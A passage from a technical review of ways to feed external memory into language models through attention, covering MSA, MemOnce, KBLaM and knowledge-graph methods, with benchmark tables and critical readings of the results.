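MSA's whole lead over the larger model comes from two of the nine sets, MS MARCO and 2WikiMultiHopQA. On the other seven, MSA averages 3.63 and the RAG system with the larger model averages 3.66, which is still a good result for a model with about a sixtieth of the weights. The comparison with the small model is uneven, because MSA had extra training on 159 billion tokens of retrieval examples, while the RAG systems used Qwen3-4B as released. MSA could also search several times. When limited to one search, the earlier version of MSA fell from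 4.02 to 3.25 on HotpotQA, whose questions require two documents, while plain RAG with ten passages scored 3.79.

Chen and colleagues ran the system at the 100 million tokens given in the paper's title, using two graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The routing keys took up about 56 gigabytes of this memory, and the averaged keys and values stayed in ordinary computer memory until a document was selected. But the only test they report at 100 million tokens is MS MARCO, where the score fell from 4.02 with 16,000 tokens to 3.67. MSA also had its largest lead on this set. Their tests of finding planted facts in long text stop at one million tokens, where accuracy was 94.8%, down from 98.8% at 32,000. They report no results at 100 million tokens on questions that need several documents.

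### MemOnce

In MSA, each layer in the upper half of the model selects stored passages separately. *MemOnce* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2026) selects them once per question and uses that selection in every attention layer.

Their system divides stored text into segments of up to 512 tokens and runs them through the model. It keeps only the final-layer vectors of the last eighth of each segment's tokens, which is 64 vectors for a full segment. These tokens can attend to the whole segment, so their vectors can carry information from all of it. A small network turns the last of these vectors into an index vector of 1,024 numbers.

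When a question arrives, the model reads it once, and the same network produces an index vector for it. The system selects the 64 segments whose index vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the question's, puts them in their original order and adds the 16 most recent segments, for a total of at most 5,120 stored vectors. Each attention layer converts these same vectors into its own keys and values, whereas an ordinary KV cache stores separate keys and values for every layer. The layer places the converted keys and values before the question's own and applies a single softmax across both. The larger version uses Qwen3.5-4B, in which only 8 of the 32 layers use full attention and the others compress earlier text into a fixed-size summary.

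A single selection is fast. With 128,000 stored tokens, Nie and colleagues measured 64 milliseconds per lookup, 60 of them spent reading the question. M+, an older system that searches in every layer, took 773 milliseconds. But the selection depends only on the question and the most recent text. If the first document mentions a person the question doesn't, the model can't search for that person before answering.

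Training leaves the language model frozen and changes the index network, the matrices that produce keys and values from stored vectors, and an adapter that is active only while the system stores text or prepares a search. The training data is a million conversations in which a larger model wrote the final answers and marked the earlier turns that contained the evidence. The adapter is off while the model answers, so the model's other abilities hardly change. With 32,000 tokens in memory, it averaged 66.0% on three tests of general knowledge and reasoning, compared with 65.9% for the original model.

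Most of the tests concern long conversations, not encyclopedic facts. The model must recall what a user said many sessions ago or detect that a later statement replaced an earlier one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three systems built on Qwen3.5-4B.

| Test | Stored tokens (approximate) | Everything in the prompt | RAG | MemOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemBench | 4,000 | 82.6 | 70.7 | 84.3 |
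| LoCoMo | 21,000 | 69.6 | 45.1 | 67.0 |
| LongMemEval | 115,000 | 42.2 | 52.4 | 47.4 |
| PersonaMem-128 | 128,000 | 43.5 | 51.0 | 53.6 |
| PersonaMem-1M | 1 million | 33.6 | 45.2 | 48.0 |
| HotpotQA | 1.35 million | 26.6 | 52.2 | 59.4 |

Over the first five tests, MemOnce averaged 60.1%, against 54.3% with everything in the prompt and 52.9% for RAG. With only the most recent segments available, MemOnce averaged 36.8%, so retrieval clearly mattered. RAG did better on LongMemEval, which Nie and colleagues attribute to its access to the exact wording. However, their RAG system was fairly weak. It retrieved eight past dialogues with a small general-purpose encoder not trained on marked evidence, while MemOnce could draw on 64 segments and had been trained to find them. The results therefore don't separate the benefit of reading through attention from the benefit of a better search.

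The two tests at a million tokens or more have 500 questions each. PersonaMem-1M offers four choices, so guessing would give 25%. MemOnce scored 37.4% without long-term retrieval, so its memory added about 11 points. HotpotQA has open-ended questions and is a stronger test. Nie and colleagues also ran it with no stored text, and MemOnce answered 19.6% of questions correctly, the RAG system 15.6%, and the original model 10.6%. If each system is measured by how much the stored text improved its score, MemOnce's lead over RAG shrinks from 7.2 points to 3.2. Nie and colleagues don't explain why MemOnce, whose model weights are frozen, does so much better than the original model when neither has stored text.

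### How the designs differ

| Design | What selects the passages | Where they enter | What training changes | What to recompute when a document changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder | Separate retriever | Decoder's cross-attention, one softmax over all passages | Whole reading model | The passage's search vector; the encoder rereads passages for each question anyway |
| RETRO | Separate retriever, for every chunk | Cross-attention in some layers | Whole model, or only the added parts | Search vectors of the affected chunks; the encoder reruns anyway |
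| Memorizing Transformers | The model's own attention, for every query | One layer, with its own softmax and a gate | Whole model | Saved keys and values of the changed text and of text after it |
| DecoupledRAG | Separate retriever | Cross-attention in every layer, with its own softmax | Small added matrices | The passage's search vector and its saved vectors |
| MSA | Routing keys in the upper half of the layers | The prompt's own softmax, then the prompt itself as text | Whole model | The document's averaged keys, values and routing keys |
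| MemOnce | Index vector from the final layer, once per question | The prompt's own softmax, in every attention layer | Small added parts | Vectors of the changed segment and of any later one encoded with it in view |

MSA and MemOnce select passages inside the model, using vectors added only for searching rather than the ordinary attention keys. Both learn these vectors from examples in which a person or an automated process has labeled the relevant text. The labels ease the difficulty TOME had in learning to retrieve information and use it at the same time. They matter a great deal in MSA, where removing the retrieval training lowered the earlier version's average on the four sets from 3.69 to 2.54. Memorizing Transformers needed no such labels, but it searched a single document with keys that the model already used for attention.

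Because MSA encodes each document separately, correcting a document about Darwin requires reprocessing only that document. But documents stored this way have never attended to one another, as they would have in a single prompt. *Decoupled Attention Fusion* (2026) calls the resulting difference a "KV cache mismatch" and tries to repair it when the question arrives by letting a small set of important tokens from different documents attend to one another. MSA gets some of the same effect by adding the text it has found to the question and searching again. Even so, Chen and colleagues report that MSA has difficulty when the evidence is spread over several documents that depend closely on one another.

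## How can a knowledge base be added to a trained language model through its attention layers?

Most triples make sense on their own, so they lose less than documents do when a model encodes them separately. KBLaM relies on this by encoding each triple separately as a *knowledge token*, which consists of one key and one value for every attention layer. A trained language model can then search thousands of these tokens without any change to its original weights. Wang and colleagues presented KBLaM at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, and other teams have since rebuilt it and tested it on other data.

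### From a triple to a knowledge token

KBLaM starts with a knowledge base that other software has already extracted from documents. One of the triples that Wang and colleagues used describes an invented product, ReefPulse Jellyfish, with the property "objectives" and the value "to provide real-time alerts, support remote monitoring, and improve home safety". KBLaM encodes this triple in four steps.

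1. A program writes two strings. The key string is "The objectives of ReefPulse Jellyfish", and the value string is the value as it stands.

2. A sentence encoder, OpenAI's ada-002, converts each string into a vector of 1,536 numbers.

3. Llama 3 8B, the language model in their experiments, has 32 attention layers. For each layer, KBLaM multiplies the first vector by a key matrix and the second by a value matrix. The results have 4,096 numbers each, like the model's own token vectors. These matrices, the *linear adapters*, differ from layer to layer but are the same for every triple.

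4. KBLaM saves the 32 keys and 32 values to disk.

The adapters learn to map the encoder's vectors to the language model's, so they can also encode triples that did not exist during training. However, all 32 values are linear transformations of the same 1,536 numbers, so no layer can recover a detail that the encoder drops. This makes exact names and numbers a weak point.

### The formula

In an ordinary attention layer of Llama 3, each prompt token attends to itself and to earlier tokens. KBLaM lets it attend to every knowledge token as well. With a store of $M$ triples, the output for token $n$ of the prompt is

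$$\tilde{y}_n=\frac{\sum_{m=1}^{M} e^{\tilde{w}_{n,m}}\,\tilde{v}_m+\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{w_{n,i}}\,v_i}{\sum_{m=1}^{M} e^{\tilde{w}_{n,m}}+\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{w_{n,i}}}$$

with the scores

$$\tilde{w}_{n,m}=\frac{\tilde{q}_n\cdot\tilde{k}_m}{\sqrt{D}},\qquad w_{n,i}=\frac{q_n\cdot k_i}{\sqrt{D}}$$

KBLaM adds the terms with a tilde. $\tilde{k}_m$ and $\tilde{v}_m$ are the key and value of fact $m$ in this layer, $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the key and value of prompt token $i$, and $D$ is the length of a key. This is the usual softmax average over facts and prompt tokens together, so all their weights add up to one.

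Every prompt token has two queries. The usual one, $q_n$, is computed with the model's original query matrix and compared only with the keys of prompt tokens. The second, $\tilde{q}_n=\tilde{W}_Q x_n$, is computed from the same token vector $x_n$ with a new matrix and compared only with the keys of facts. $\tilde{W}_Q$ is initialized as a copy of the original query matrix and then trained. If both queries used the same matrix, training it to retrieve facts better would also change how the model processes ordinary text.

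Knowledge tokens have no queries, so they attend neither to one another nor to the prompt. With $M$ knowledge tokens and a prompt of $N$ tokens, the table of attention weights therefore has $N$ rows and $M+N$ columns. Ordinary attention gives a square table, and Wang and colleagues call their version *rectangular attention*.

Suppose that for the last token of "What are the objectives of ReefPulse Jellyfish?", the exponentials of the attention scores add up to 60 over the prompt tokens and are 36, 3 and 1 for three stored facts. Dividing by the total of 100 gives 36% of the attention weight to the fact that answers the question, 4% to the other two facts combined, and 60% to the prompt.

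The same calculation can be written as two softmaxes, as Huang, Tsang and colleagues (2025), in *AtlasKV*, show:

$$\tilde{y}_n=\lambda_n F_n+(1-\lambda_n)\,T_n$$

Here $F_n$ is the weighted average over the facts alone, $T_n$ is the weighted average over the prompt alone, and $\lambda_n$ is the facts' share of the exponentials, 0.4 in the example. $\lambda_n$ resembles the gate in Memorizing Transformers, except that it depends on how well the facts match each token, while that gate is fixed for each head. If the facts' three exponentials had added up to only 2, the facts would have received 2/62 of the weight, or about 3%.

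With no facts in the store, every term with a tilde disappears and the formula becomes ordinary attention. The model then gives exactly the same output as the original Llama 3. This guarantee covers only an empty store, because even irrelevant facts take some weight from the prompt. (For stores larger than the 100 triples used in training, KBLaM lowers the fact scores to keep the facts' total weight roughly steady.)

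### Editing one fact at a time

Each knowledge token depends only on its own triple. To change the objectives of ReefPulse Jellyfish, a program encodes the new value text and multiplies the resulting vector by the 32 value matrices. The key stays the same because it isn't computed from the value text. Adding a triple adds one term to both the numerator and denominator of the formula, and deleting a triple removes one from each. None of these edits requires training or changes any other fact's vectors.

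Facts still affect one another when the model attends to them. They share one softmax, so a new entry whose key resembles the question takes attention weight from the correct one. An edit doesn't require recomputing the old entries, but it can change the answers that depend on them.

The order of the facts does not matter, because attention sums over them, whereas in a long list of facts in a prompt, a fact's position can affect how a model uses it. Knowledge tokens also take up no space in the prompt, so people can add more than 10,000 triples to a model whose prompt can hold only about 8,000 tokens.

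The computation in KBLaM grows in proportion to the number of facts. Microsoft's post *Introducing KBLaM* equates 10,000 triples with about 200,000 tokens of text, or about 20 tokens each. For a question of 20 tokens, each attention head compares 20 queries with 10,000 fact keys, making 200,000 comparisons. If the same facts were in the prompt as text, their 200,000 tokens would attend to one another, which takes about 20 billion comparisons per head, and doubling the text would quadruple that number. The feed-forward layers would also process all of those tokens, whereas in KBLaM they process only the question.

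However, the text version does much of its computation on the first question. If the system keeps the facts' keys and values in a KV cache, a later question of 20 tokens needs about 4 million comparisons with them. That is 20 times as many as KBLaM needs, compared with 100,000 times as many for the first question.

Knowledge tokens resemble such a cache in form, since both consist of keys and values for every layer. Each entry in a cache depends on the text before it, so editing the cache takes a lot of computation, but the encoding of one fact can also draw on earlier facts. Knowledge tokens lack this advantage because they come from an outside encoder that processes each triple separately.

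Rectangular attention also differs from cross-attention, which would keep only the fact terms in the formula. Later papers don't always make this distinction. For example, Yu and colleagues, whose TokenMem gives stored passages a separate softmax, list KBLaM as a cross-attention method.

### Training on invented facts

Training leaves Llama 3's weights unchanged and adjusts only the key adapters, the value adapters and the new query matrices. By the dimensions above, these come to about 940 million weights, a little over a tenth of the language model's size and more than a hundred times what TokenMem trains. TokenMem can reuse the model's own matrices because the model itself encodes the stored passages, while KBLaM has to convert vectors from a different network.

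Each training example consists of a small knowledge base, a question about it and the correct answer. The adapters are adjusted to raise the probability of that answer:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \log p_{\theta,\phi}(A \mid Q, \text{KB})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the new weights and $\phi$ for the frozen ones. Nothing in this objective identifies the right triple. Facts as Experts had a separate loss for retrieving the wrong fact, and MSA trained on labeled documents, but KBLaM's attention has to learn the search from the answers alone. Even so, the attention weights in the middle of the trained network usually rank the right triple first. Wang and colleagues did not try to supervise the search because they saw no clear way to decide which tokens, heads or layers to supervise.

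Wang and colleagues used GPT to invent the facts. They had it combine 30 kinds of object, such as a restaurant or a software tool, with 30 sources of ideas, such as marine life or famous scientists. For each of the 900 combinations, GPT generated 50 names, and for each name it wrote a description, a set of objectives and a purpose. This produced 45,000 names and about 135,000 triples. Wang and colleagues used 120,000 of the triples for training and kept 15,000 for testing.

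GPT was instructed to write values with low correlation to the names. When Llama 3 was asked to describe the objectives of ReefPulse Jellyfish without any facts, it made up an aquarium monitor that measures acidity and ammonia. The stored value is about home safety, which is hard to predict without reading the knowledge token. If it had been about aquariums, the model could have predicted much of the answer from the name, and training would have done little to improve the adapters.

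GPT did not always follow this instruction. For example, the stored objective of Tidal Surge is to generate clean and sustainable energy, and Hertz Horizons is a music production company. Without any facts, Llama 3 guessed that Tidal Surge was a tidal energy project and that Hertz Horizons produced music. The paper prints sample answers for only five synthetic triples, including these two, so guessable values may not be rare in the data.

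For every training question, the team drew 10 to 100 triples at random. Depending on the question, one, several or none of them were relevant, and the rest were distractors. The questions were of four kinds:

- Simple questions ask for one value, as in "What's the description of Samosa Sage?"
- Multi-entity questions ask for several values at once, such as the purpose of one thing and the description of another.
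- Open-ended questions add a request for an opinion or explanation, for example about the social effects of a restaurant's objectives.
- Unanswerable questions concern something absent from the store. The correct reply is "Sorry I cannot find relevant information in the KB."

Each training batch contained 10% unanswerable questions and 30% of each of the other three kinds. Training the adapters took 20,000 updates of 400 questions each, which ran in one or two days on a single GPU with 80 GB of memory.

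Keeping the knowledge bases small during training was crucial. Wang and colleagues don't explain why, but the difficulty that de Jong and colleagues described for TOME probably applies here too. The adapters start out random, so their attention to the facts is nearly random as well. With 10 facts, the right one still gets enough weight for its benefit to influence training, but with 10,000 its influence would be tiny.

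### Answers on synthetic data and on the Enron emails

The team tested KBLaM on the 15,000 held-out triples and on a knowledge base that a small language model had extracted from the emails of the energy company Enron. They compared it with plain Llama 3, given either all the facts as text in the prompt or no facts. For each test, they used five random seeds with 100 questions per seed and drew a new knowledge base for each question. The published results are averages over the 500 questions.

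BERTScore measured the quality of answers to simple and two-entity questions by comparing their words with those of a reference answer, using the similarity of the words' vectors. GPT-4 scored answers to open-ended questions from 0 to 5, based on how well the answer was grounded in the stored fact and how reasonable the rest was. The grading instructions were lenient, since one of the sample answers gets a 5 for doing little more than repeating the fact.

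On the synthetic data, KBLaM scored about as well as the model with the facts in its prompt, at least up to 200 triples, where the prompt version ran out of memory. On Enron, KBLaM's scores dropped well below that level but stayed above those of the model without facts. That model could only guess about obscure companies and internal documents, so beating it shows only that some of the knowledge base's content reached KBLaM's answers.

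The sample answers give a better idea of what the drop means. On synthetic facts, KBLaM mostly reproduces the stored text with small changes. It gives the objectives of ReefPulse Jellyfish as real-time monitoring, sending alerts and improving home safety, and it turns the "sustainable" energy of Tidal Surge into "renewable" energy. On Enron, the changes are larger:

| Stored fact from Enron | KBLaM's answer |
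|---|---|
| Sitraka provides internet software technologies for IT organizations | A software company providing networking solutions for businesses |
| Unocal aims to secure OPIC funds for offshore oil and gas projects | Securing offshore oil and gas reserves |
| TBWA/Chiat/Day aims to eliminate private offices and cubicles and to promote collaboration | Promoting face-to-face collaboration and eliminating conference rooms |
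| Go2net Mail is for sending and receiving emails | Used for sending and receiving emails |

Wang and colleagues say that these answers keep the general meaning, but this overstates the accuracy of the second and third. Unocal wanted money from a particular source, not oil reserves, and the advertising agency gave up private offices, not conference rooms. BERTScore is poor at catching such errors because "private office" and "conference room" have similar vectors. The documentation that Wang and colleagues published with their code is blunter than the paper, warning that on unfamiliar knowledge bases the answers can be incomplete, reworded or "at times entirely incorrect".

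### Results from other teams

KBLaM does worse than putting the facts in the prompt as text, even when its adapters have been trained on the same kind of data as the test. In *SR-KI*, Yu, Huang and Liu (2025) built their own version of KBLaM on the language model Qwen2.5-7B, with Chinese triples from Wikidata. They gave each triple a random letter as an identifier and stored the letter as a second fact. The model had to state both the answer and the letter, a simple way of citing its source. The questions used the stored names and relations in one test and aliases from Wikidata in another. The table gives averages over simple and multi-entity questions with 100 triples.

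| Measure | Facts in the prompt | KBLaM |
|---|---|---|
| Answer, stored names (BERTScore) | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Answer, aliases (BERTScore) | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Correct letter, stored names | 67% | 97% |
| Correct letter, aliases | 57% | 89% |

BERTScore measures how similar an answer is to the reference answer, not the percentage of correct answers, and unrelated text can score below zero. In the first row, KBLaM still does worse than the model given the facts as text, which copied the answers almost perfectly, even though only KBLaM's adapters had been trained on questions in this format. That difference in training probably also explains a good part of KBLaM's lead on the letters, and a letter is also easy to store in a vector. The results with aliases are more encouraging for KBLaM, since its sentence encoder can match a name to a different wording of it. They are also a little surprising,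 because a language model that reads both versions as text should be able to do the same.

Huang and colleagues attributed the drop on Enron to the training data. All 135,000 synthetic triples share just three properties, so the adapters are never trained on keys such as "the cause of" or "the birthplace of". Huang and colleagues trained adapters with an equivalent attention formula on about 20,000 triples from a large knowledge graph with thousands of different relations. GPT-4o rated the new system's answers as much closer to the correct ones than KBLaM's.

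Two of their three test sets came from related knowledge graphs by the same method as the new training data, which favors the new system. Enron is the fairer test and should have favored KBLaM, because its questions use the same three properties as KBLaM's synthetic triples. The new system, trained on varied relations, still did better. With 100 Enron triples and no pruning of the store, its attention ranked the right triple first for 76% of questions, compared with 51% for KBLaM. Both used the same sentence encoder, so much of KBLaM's weakness on Enron seems to come from its narrow training data rather than from rectangular attention. Wang and colleagues had suspected this and recommended larger and more varied synthetic data, or data modeled on a real knowledge base.

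### Which encoder, and how many layers?

Wang and colleagues also replaced OpenAI's encoder with several open-source ones, and KBLaM still worked, but not as well. Encoders with longer vectors generally did better. This fits the idea that the encoder limits how much of a fact can reach the model, although the better encoders may also have been better trained.

The other experiment varied how many layers receive facts. Supplying them to every third layer saves memory and computation, and the answers were about as good as when every layer had them. However, the model more often refused questions it could have answered. With facts in only every tenth layer, or three or four of the 32, the answers got worse and the model never refused.

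To explain this, the team measured how much the keys and values vary between triples in each layer. They hardly vary in the early layers, so knowledge tokens there can carry little information about any particular fact. Wang and colleagues suspect that these early tokens serve as a *soft prompt*, a set of trained vectors that steers the model as a written instruction would. On this view, the later layers supply the facts, and the early layers lead the model to answer from the knowledge base or to refuse.

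The experiment doesn't settle whether this explanation is right, because supplying facts to every tenth layer removes knowledge tokens from both early and late layers and also reduces the number of trained weights. A direct test would remove knowledge tokens from only the early layers and check whether refusals disappear while the answers stay good. If the explanation is right, KBLaM's adapters have learned both how to read facts and how to behave when facts are present, and a new knowledge base needs only the ability to read facts.

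### The cost of a new knowledge base

Training the adapters takes a day or two, and someone must turn the source documents into triples. Wang and colleagues say the training needs to be done only once because the adapters carry over to other collections, and they cite Enron as the example. In their code's documentation, however, they advise users to make sure the training data is similar enough to the intended knowledge base. Given the Enron answers, following that advice is safer. A hospital or a law firm would probably have to train adapters on triples like its own, though it could then edit individual facts without further training. Changing the language model or the sentence encoder would also require new adapters, since the adapters translate between those two particular networks.

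The training questions were also simple, and none required several steps of reasoning. Microsoft says KBLaM needs more research on complex reasoning and other subject areas before anyone can deploy it at scale. The documentation recommends it for research only.

Complex questions also challenge the assumption that lets KBLaM use little compute, which is that facts are independent. According to Microsoft's post, this assumption is reasonable for most facts. For example, KBLaM's name and the place where the research was done don't help to predict each other. But a question can require two facts that are independent in this sense. Someone who asks in which country the system named KBLaM was developed needs the place from one triple and the country from another, and nothing in the store connects the two. Wang and colleagues propose attention structures that would link a triple to any other whose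 name matches its value, which would turn the list of facts back into a graph.

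## Can attention follow the links of a knowledge graph?

When every triple is a separate knowledge token, following a link takes another lookup. Suppose Mara works for Northwind. Northwind has its office in Oslo, and another company, Halden, has its office in Bergen. Someone asks, "In which city does Mara's employer have its office?" Answering requires two facts, and the question doesn't mention Northwind, which connects them.

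### Two links, two lookups

Each key has five positions, one each for Mara, Northwind, Halden, "employer" and "city". The question mentions Mara, an employer and a city, so its query is (1, 0, 0, 1, 1). The scores below are dot products, not divided by $\sqrt{d}$.

| Stored fact | Key | Weight for the query (1, 0, 0, 1, 1) | Weight for the query (0, 1, 0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara, employer, Northwind | (2, 0, 0, 2, 0) | 0.79 (score 4) | 0.02 (score 0) |
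| Northwind, city, Oslo | (0, 2, 0, 0, 2) | 0.11 (score 2) | 0.87 (score 4) |
| Halden, city, Bergen | (0, 0, 2, 0, 2) | 0.11 (score 2) | 0.12 (score 2) |

The first lookup finds Mara's employer but gives Oslo and Bergen equal weight, because nothing in the question favors one company over the other. In a store with a thousand companies, all thousand cities would tie. Once the lookup has added Northwind to the residual stream, a later layer can produce the query in the last column, which gives Oslo the most weight. The two lookups can't run in parallel because the second query contains the answer to the first.

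The later layer also has to drop the part of the question that the earlier layer answered. If it simply added Northwind to the old query, giving (1, 1, 0, 1, 1), the two useful facts would each get a weight of 0.47, and the layer would return something halfway between Northwind and Oslo.

### What later layers can do

A model with dozens of layers can perform several lookups in a row, and some earlier systems learned to do so. Miller and colleagues' network searched repeatedly, and TOME's second search could correct its first. KBLaM's training questions never required chained lookups. To chain them, its later layers would have to turn a value adapter's output into a vector that matches a key adapter's output. Both adapters start from the same sentence encoder, which probably gives "Northwind" and "The city of Northwind" similar vectors, but training never rewarded matching the two adapters'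 outputs.

Some limits would remain even with suitable training. A chain can't have more links than there are layers left after the first successful lookup, and KBLaM's keys hardly differ between facts in the early layers, so its chains would have to start late. Errors also carry forward. If each lookup found the right fact 90% of the time, independently of the others, three in a row would succeed only 73% of the time. And if Mara had five employers, the first lookup would blend the five companies into an average, which is a poor starting point for the next query.

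A model can get around the limit on layers by writing "Northwind" in its answer. The next token's query then starts from that word, and the model can use all its layers again. Think-on-Graph, described in *Topology-Aware Reasoning over Incomplete Knowledge Graph with Graph-Based Soft Prompting* (2026), takes this further by having a language model explore the graph step by step, following the links outside attention. The survey *Integrating Graphs, Large Language Models, and Agents* (2026) attributes unreliable answers on multi-hop questions to the lack of anything that explicitly represents or enforces the relations along the way.

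### Direction and joint facts

Separate entries also lose the way back from object to subject, unless someone stores each fact in reverse. Facts with three or more participants are a harder problem. Godavarti (2026), in *Labeled Incidence Structures for Native Transformer Modeling*, proves that splitting such facts into pairs can destroy information. The proof uses two stores that differ as wholes but contain the same pairs. Here is the same construction with two people who each work for two companies:

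| One store | Another store |
|---|---|
| Ann, Northwind, Oslo | Ann, Northwind, Bergen |
| Ann, Halden, Bergen | Ann, Halden, Oslo |
| Ben, Northwind, Bergen | Ben, Northwind, Oslo |
| Ben, Halden, Oslo | Ben, Halden, Bergen |

Each store splits into the same twelve pairs, which link every person to both companies and both cities, and every company to both cities. No model that receives only the pairs can tell where Ann works for Northwind. As Godavarti acknowledges, adding an entity for each job and linking it to the job's person, company and city restores the information. But this lengthens the path from Ann to the city.

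### Letting triples attend to the question

*Knowledge Graph Fusion via Bidirectional Information Aggregation* (Zhai, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduces knowledge graph-guided attention (KGA), in which attention runs both ways between the question and the triples. KGA requires no training and uses the language model's own matrices throughout.

1. A program finds the entities named in the question and fetches every triple within one or two links of them.

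2. The model processes each triple as a short text of its own, so each of its tokens has a query, a key and a value in every layer.

3. The triple's tokens attend to the question. The layer combines what they return into one vector and takes its dot product with the vector of the triple's last token. The result, $s_Z$, measures how relevant triple $Z$ is.

4. The question's tokens attend to the tokens of each triple. The layer adds the results to its usual output, weighted by relevance.

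Apart from a constant factor, the output for token $n$ is

$$\hat{x}_n = T_n+\sum_{Z}\alpha_Z F_{n,Z},\qquad \alpha_Z=\frac{e^{s_Z/\tau}}{\sum_{Z'}e^{s_{Z'}/\tau}}$$

where $T_n$ is the ordinary weighted average over the question, $F_{n,Z}$ is the weighted average over the tokens of triple $Z$, and $\tau$ is a setting that makes the weights more even as it rises. As in DecoupledRAG, the stored text keeps its full weight even when none of it is relevant.

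This design restores some of what KBLaM's entries lose. Each token of a triple has its own key, so a question about Northwind can match the triple in which Northwind is the object. The same matrices process "Northwind" wherever it appears, which should make it easier for the result of one lookup to match another triple. However, the triples never attend to one another, and the information they receive from the question affects only their weights. Zhai and colleagues say that KGA works on "textualized knowledge triples, not graph topology".

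They tested it with a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on SimpleQuestions, where each question needs one fact, and on the PathQuestion questions that need two.

| Facts supplied | SimpleQuestions | PathQuestion, two links |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 20.1% |
| As text in the prompt | 67.3% | 73.7% |
| Through KGA | 75.1% | 98.3% |

The last figure is impressive for such a small model with no training on the task. (A key-value memory network trained on the task scored 97.4%.) But much of the link-following had already happened when the triples were fetched. Mara's two-link neighborhood contains Northwind's city and not Halden's, because nothing connects her to Halden. A model could therefore answer "Oslo" by finding the only company with a city, without using the fact about Mara's job. Zhai and colleagues don't report how often this shortcut would have worked.

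Another test added more and more irrelevant triples. KGA's accuracy stayed fairly steady, while accuracy fell sharply when the facts were put in the prompt. This is good evidence that KGA picks out relevant triples better than prompting does, which is useful but doesn't require following a link.

The most direct evidence on whether attention follows links is one worked example. For the question "In which country is WWW_2026 held?", the store contained (WWW_2026, held in, Dubai) and (Dubai, located in, UAE). Both triples had similar relevance in the first few layers. The first triple then led slightly, and the second led clearly from layer 8 to layer 17. One would expect this order from two successive lookups. But only the second triple names a country, so the word "country" in the question could have raised its relevance by itself. A better test would add other cities and their countries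 to the store, replace Dubai in the first triple with one of those cities, and check whether the answer changes.

### Following the links before attention starts

In Ju and colleagues' Knowledge Capsules system, an ordinary program, rather than attention, follows the links. The program joins the system's triples into a graph. For each question, it finds the entity in the question, selects the relevant relations, follows them for several steps and keeps the triples whose source sentences best match the question.

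The language model then receives these triples in two forms. Their source sentences go into the prompt as text, and the triples themselves go into the KV cache as keys and values. The frozen model computed these keys and values in advance from short statements such as "SFTSV infection causes fever" (SFTSV is a virus spread by ticks). An *entity anchor* comes before the triples in the cache and consists of the keys and values of a sentence defining the main entity. Each statement was encoded separately, so the path is reflected only in which triples the program chose.

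Ju and colleagues compared the full system with ordinary RAG and with a version of GraphRAG that follows links in the same graph but supplies only text. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one.

| Model and test | Questions | RAG | GraphRAG | Knowledge Capsules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 100 | 41.0 | 44.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 120 | 22.5 | 32.5 | 33.3 |
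| Qwen2.5-7B, MedHopQA | 342 | 0.0 | 74.3 | 75.4 |
| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | 100 | 63.0 | 67.0 | 67.0 |
| Mistral-7B, HotpotQA | 120 | 36.7 | 38.3 | 40.8 |
| Mistral-7B, MedHopQA | 342 | 0.3 | 13.5 | 33.3 |

On HotpotQA, following links outside the model raised Qwen's score by 10 points over RAG, while adding vectors to the cache raised it by less than one point, which amounts to a single question. The vectors helped Qwen more on Natural Questions, where most questions need only one fact. If the vectors mainly helped the model combine facts, we would expect the larger gain on HotpotQA.

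The exception is Mistral on MedHopQA, where the score more than doubled. These questions ask which drugs interact, and only an exact database identifier counts as correct. Ju and colleagues point out that RAG's near-zero scores mostly reflect malformed identifiers. Mistral's gain may therefore also have come partly from writing identifiers correctly. The paper's results make a good case for using a graph to choose facts, but they are weak evidence that attention follows the links between those facts.

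### Putting paths into the stored vectors

In another approach, a separate network follows the links and stores what it finds in the vectors that attention searches. *Knowledge Reasoning Language Model* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this for *knowledge graph completion*, the task of filling in a missing entity, as in (Mara, works in, ?). The task can depend on following several links, since a system might infer that Mara works in Oslo from her employer and the location of its office.

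The system starts with a *graph neural network*, which gives every entity a vector and repeatedly updates it with information from linked entities. For the question about Mara, the network starts at her node. After one round, Northwind's vector reflects its link to Mara, and after two, Oslo's vector reflects the whole path. The system runs six rounds, scores every entity and keeps the 50 highest-scoring as its *knowledge memory*.

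Llama 2 7B then processes a text version of the question. In each attention layer, each token attends to the 50 entity vectors and the earlier text under one softmax, much as in KBLaM. The entity vectors serve directly as keys, and small trained matrices produce the queries and values. A second graph network helps turn the language model's final vector into a score for each entity, and the system averages that score with the first network's.

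Zhuo and colleagues removed parts of the system and retrained it on four small graphs. The table shows how often the correct entity was among the top ten.

| Graph | Full system | Without the knowledge memory | Without any graph network |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB-V1 | 70.5% | 69.1% | 61.4% |
| WN-V1 | 80.1% | 78.0% | 71.0% |
| NL-0 | 59.1% | 58.3% | 53.7% |
| NL-100 | 68.8% | 66.7% | 64.0% |

Removing the knowledge memory lowered performance by about one or two points, while removing both the graph networks and the memory lowered it by five to nine. The system therefore uses graph structure, but attention contributes only a small part of the benefit.

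The system also rarely recovered an answer that the first graph network had left out of the 50 in memory. On FB-V1, the right entity reached the top ten for 85.7% of questions when it was in memory and 0.7% when it wasn't. The rate for answers missing from memory was below 8% on 22 of the 25 test graphs. This is partly because the final score includes the graph network's own score. Still, the language model seems mainly to reorder a shortlist. In one example from Zhuo and colleagues, attention gave the most weight to the correct entity even though the graph network had not ranked it first.

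*Beyond Prefixes* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) stores vectors for links instead of entities. A network updates each link near the question's entity using up to eight neighboring links of similar meaning, then compresses the results into 32 vectors. A frozen model with 7 billion weights reads these by cross-attention in its last eight layers. On FB15k-237, a standard test of predicting missing links, the method ranked the right entity first 39.4% of the time, compared with 37.4% for the best earlier method the paper lists. Neighboring links seem to help with this prediction, but the test doesn't require the model to combine facts in an answer.

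Stored entries can also attend to one another directly. *Graph-KV* (2025) lets some retrieved passages attend to the cached keys and values of others. Wang and colleagues' proposal to connect KBLaM's triples would be similar. But changing Mara's employer could then mean recomputing Northwind's entry too. Zhuo and colleagues avoid outdated vectors by running the graph network over the whole graph for every question, which takes longer as the graph grows.

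### How should each entry be scored?

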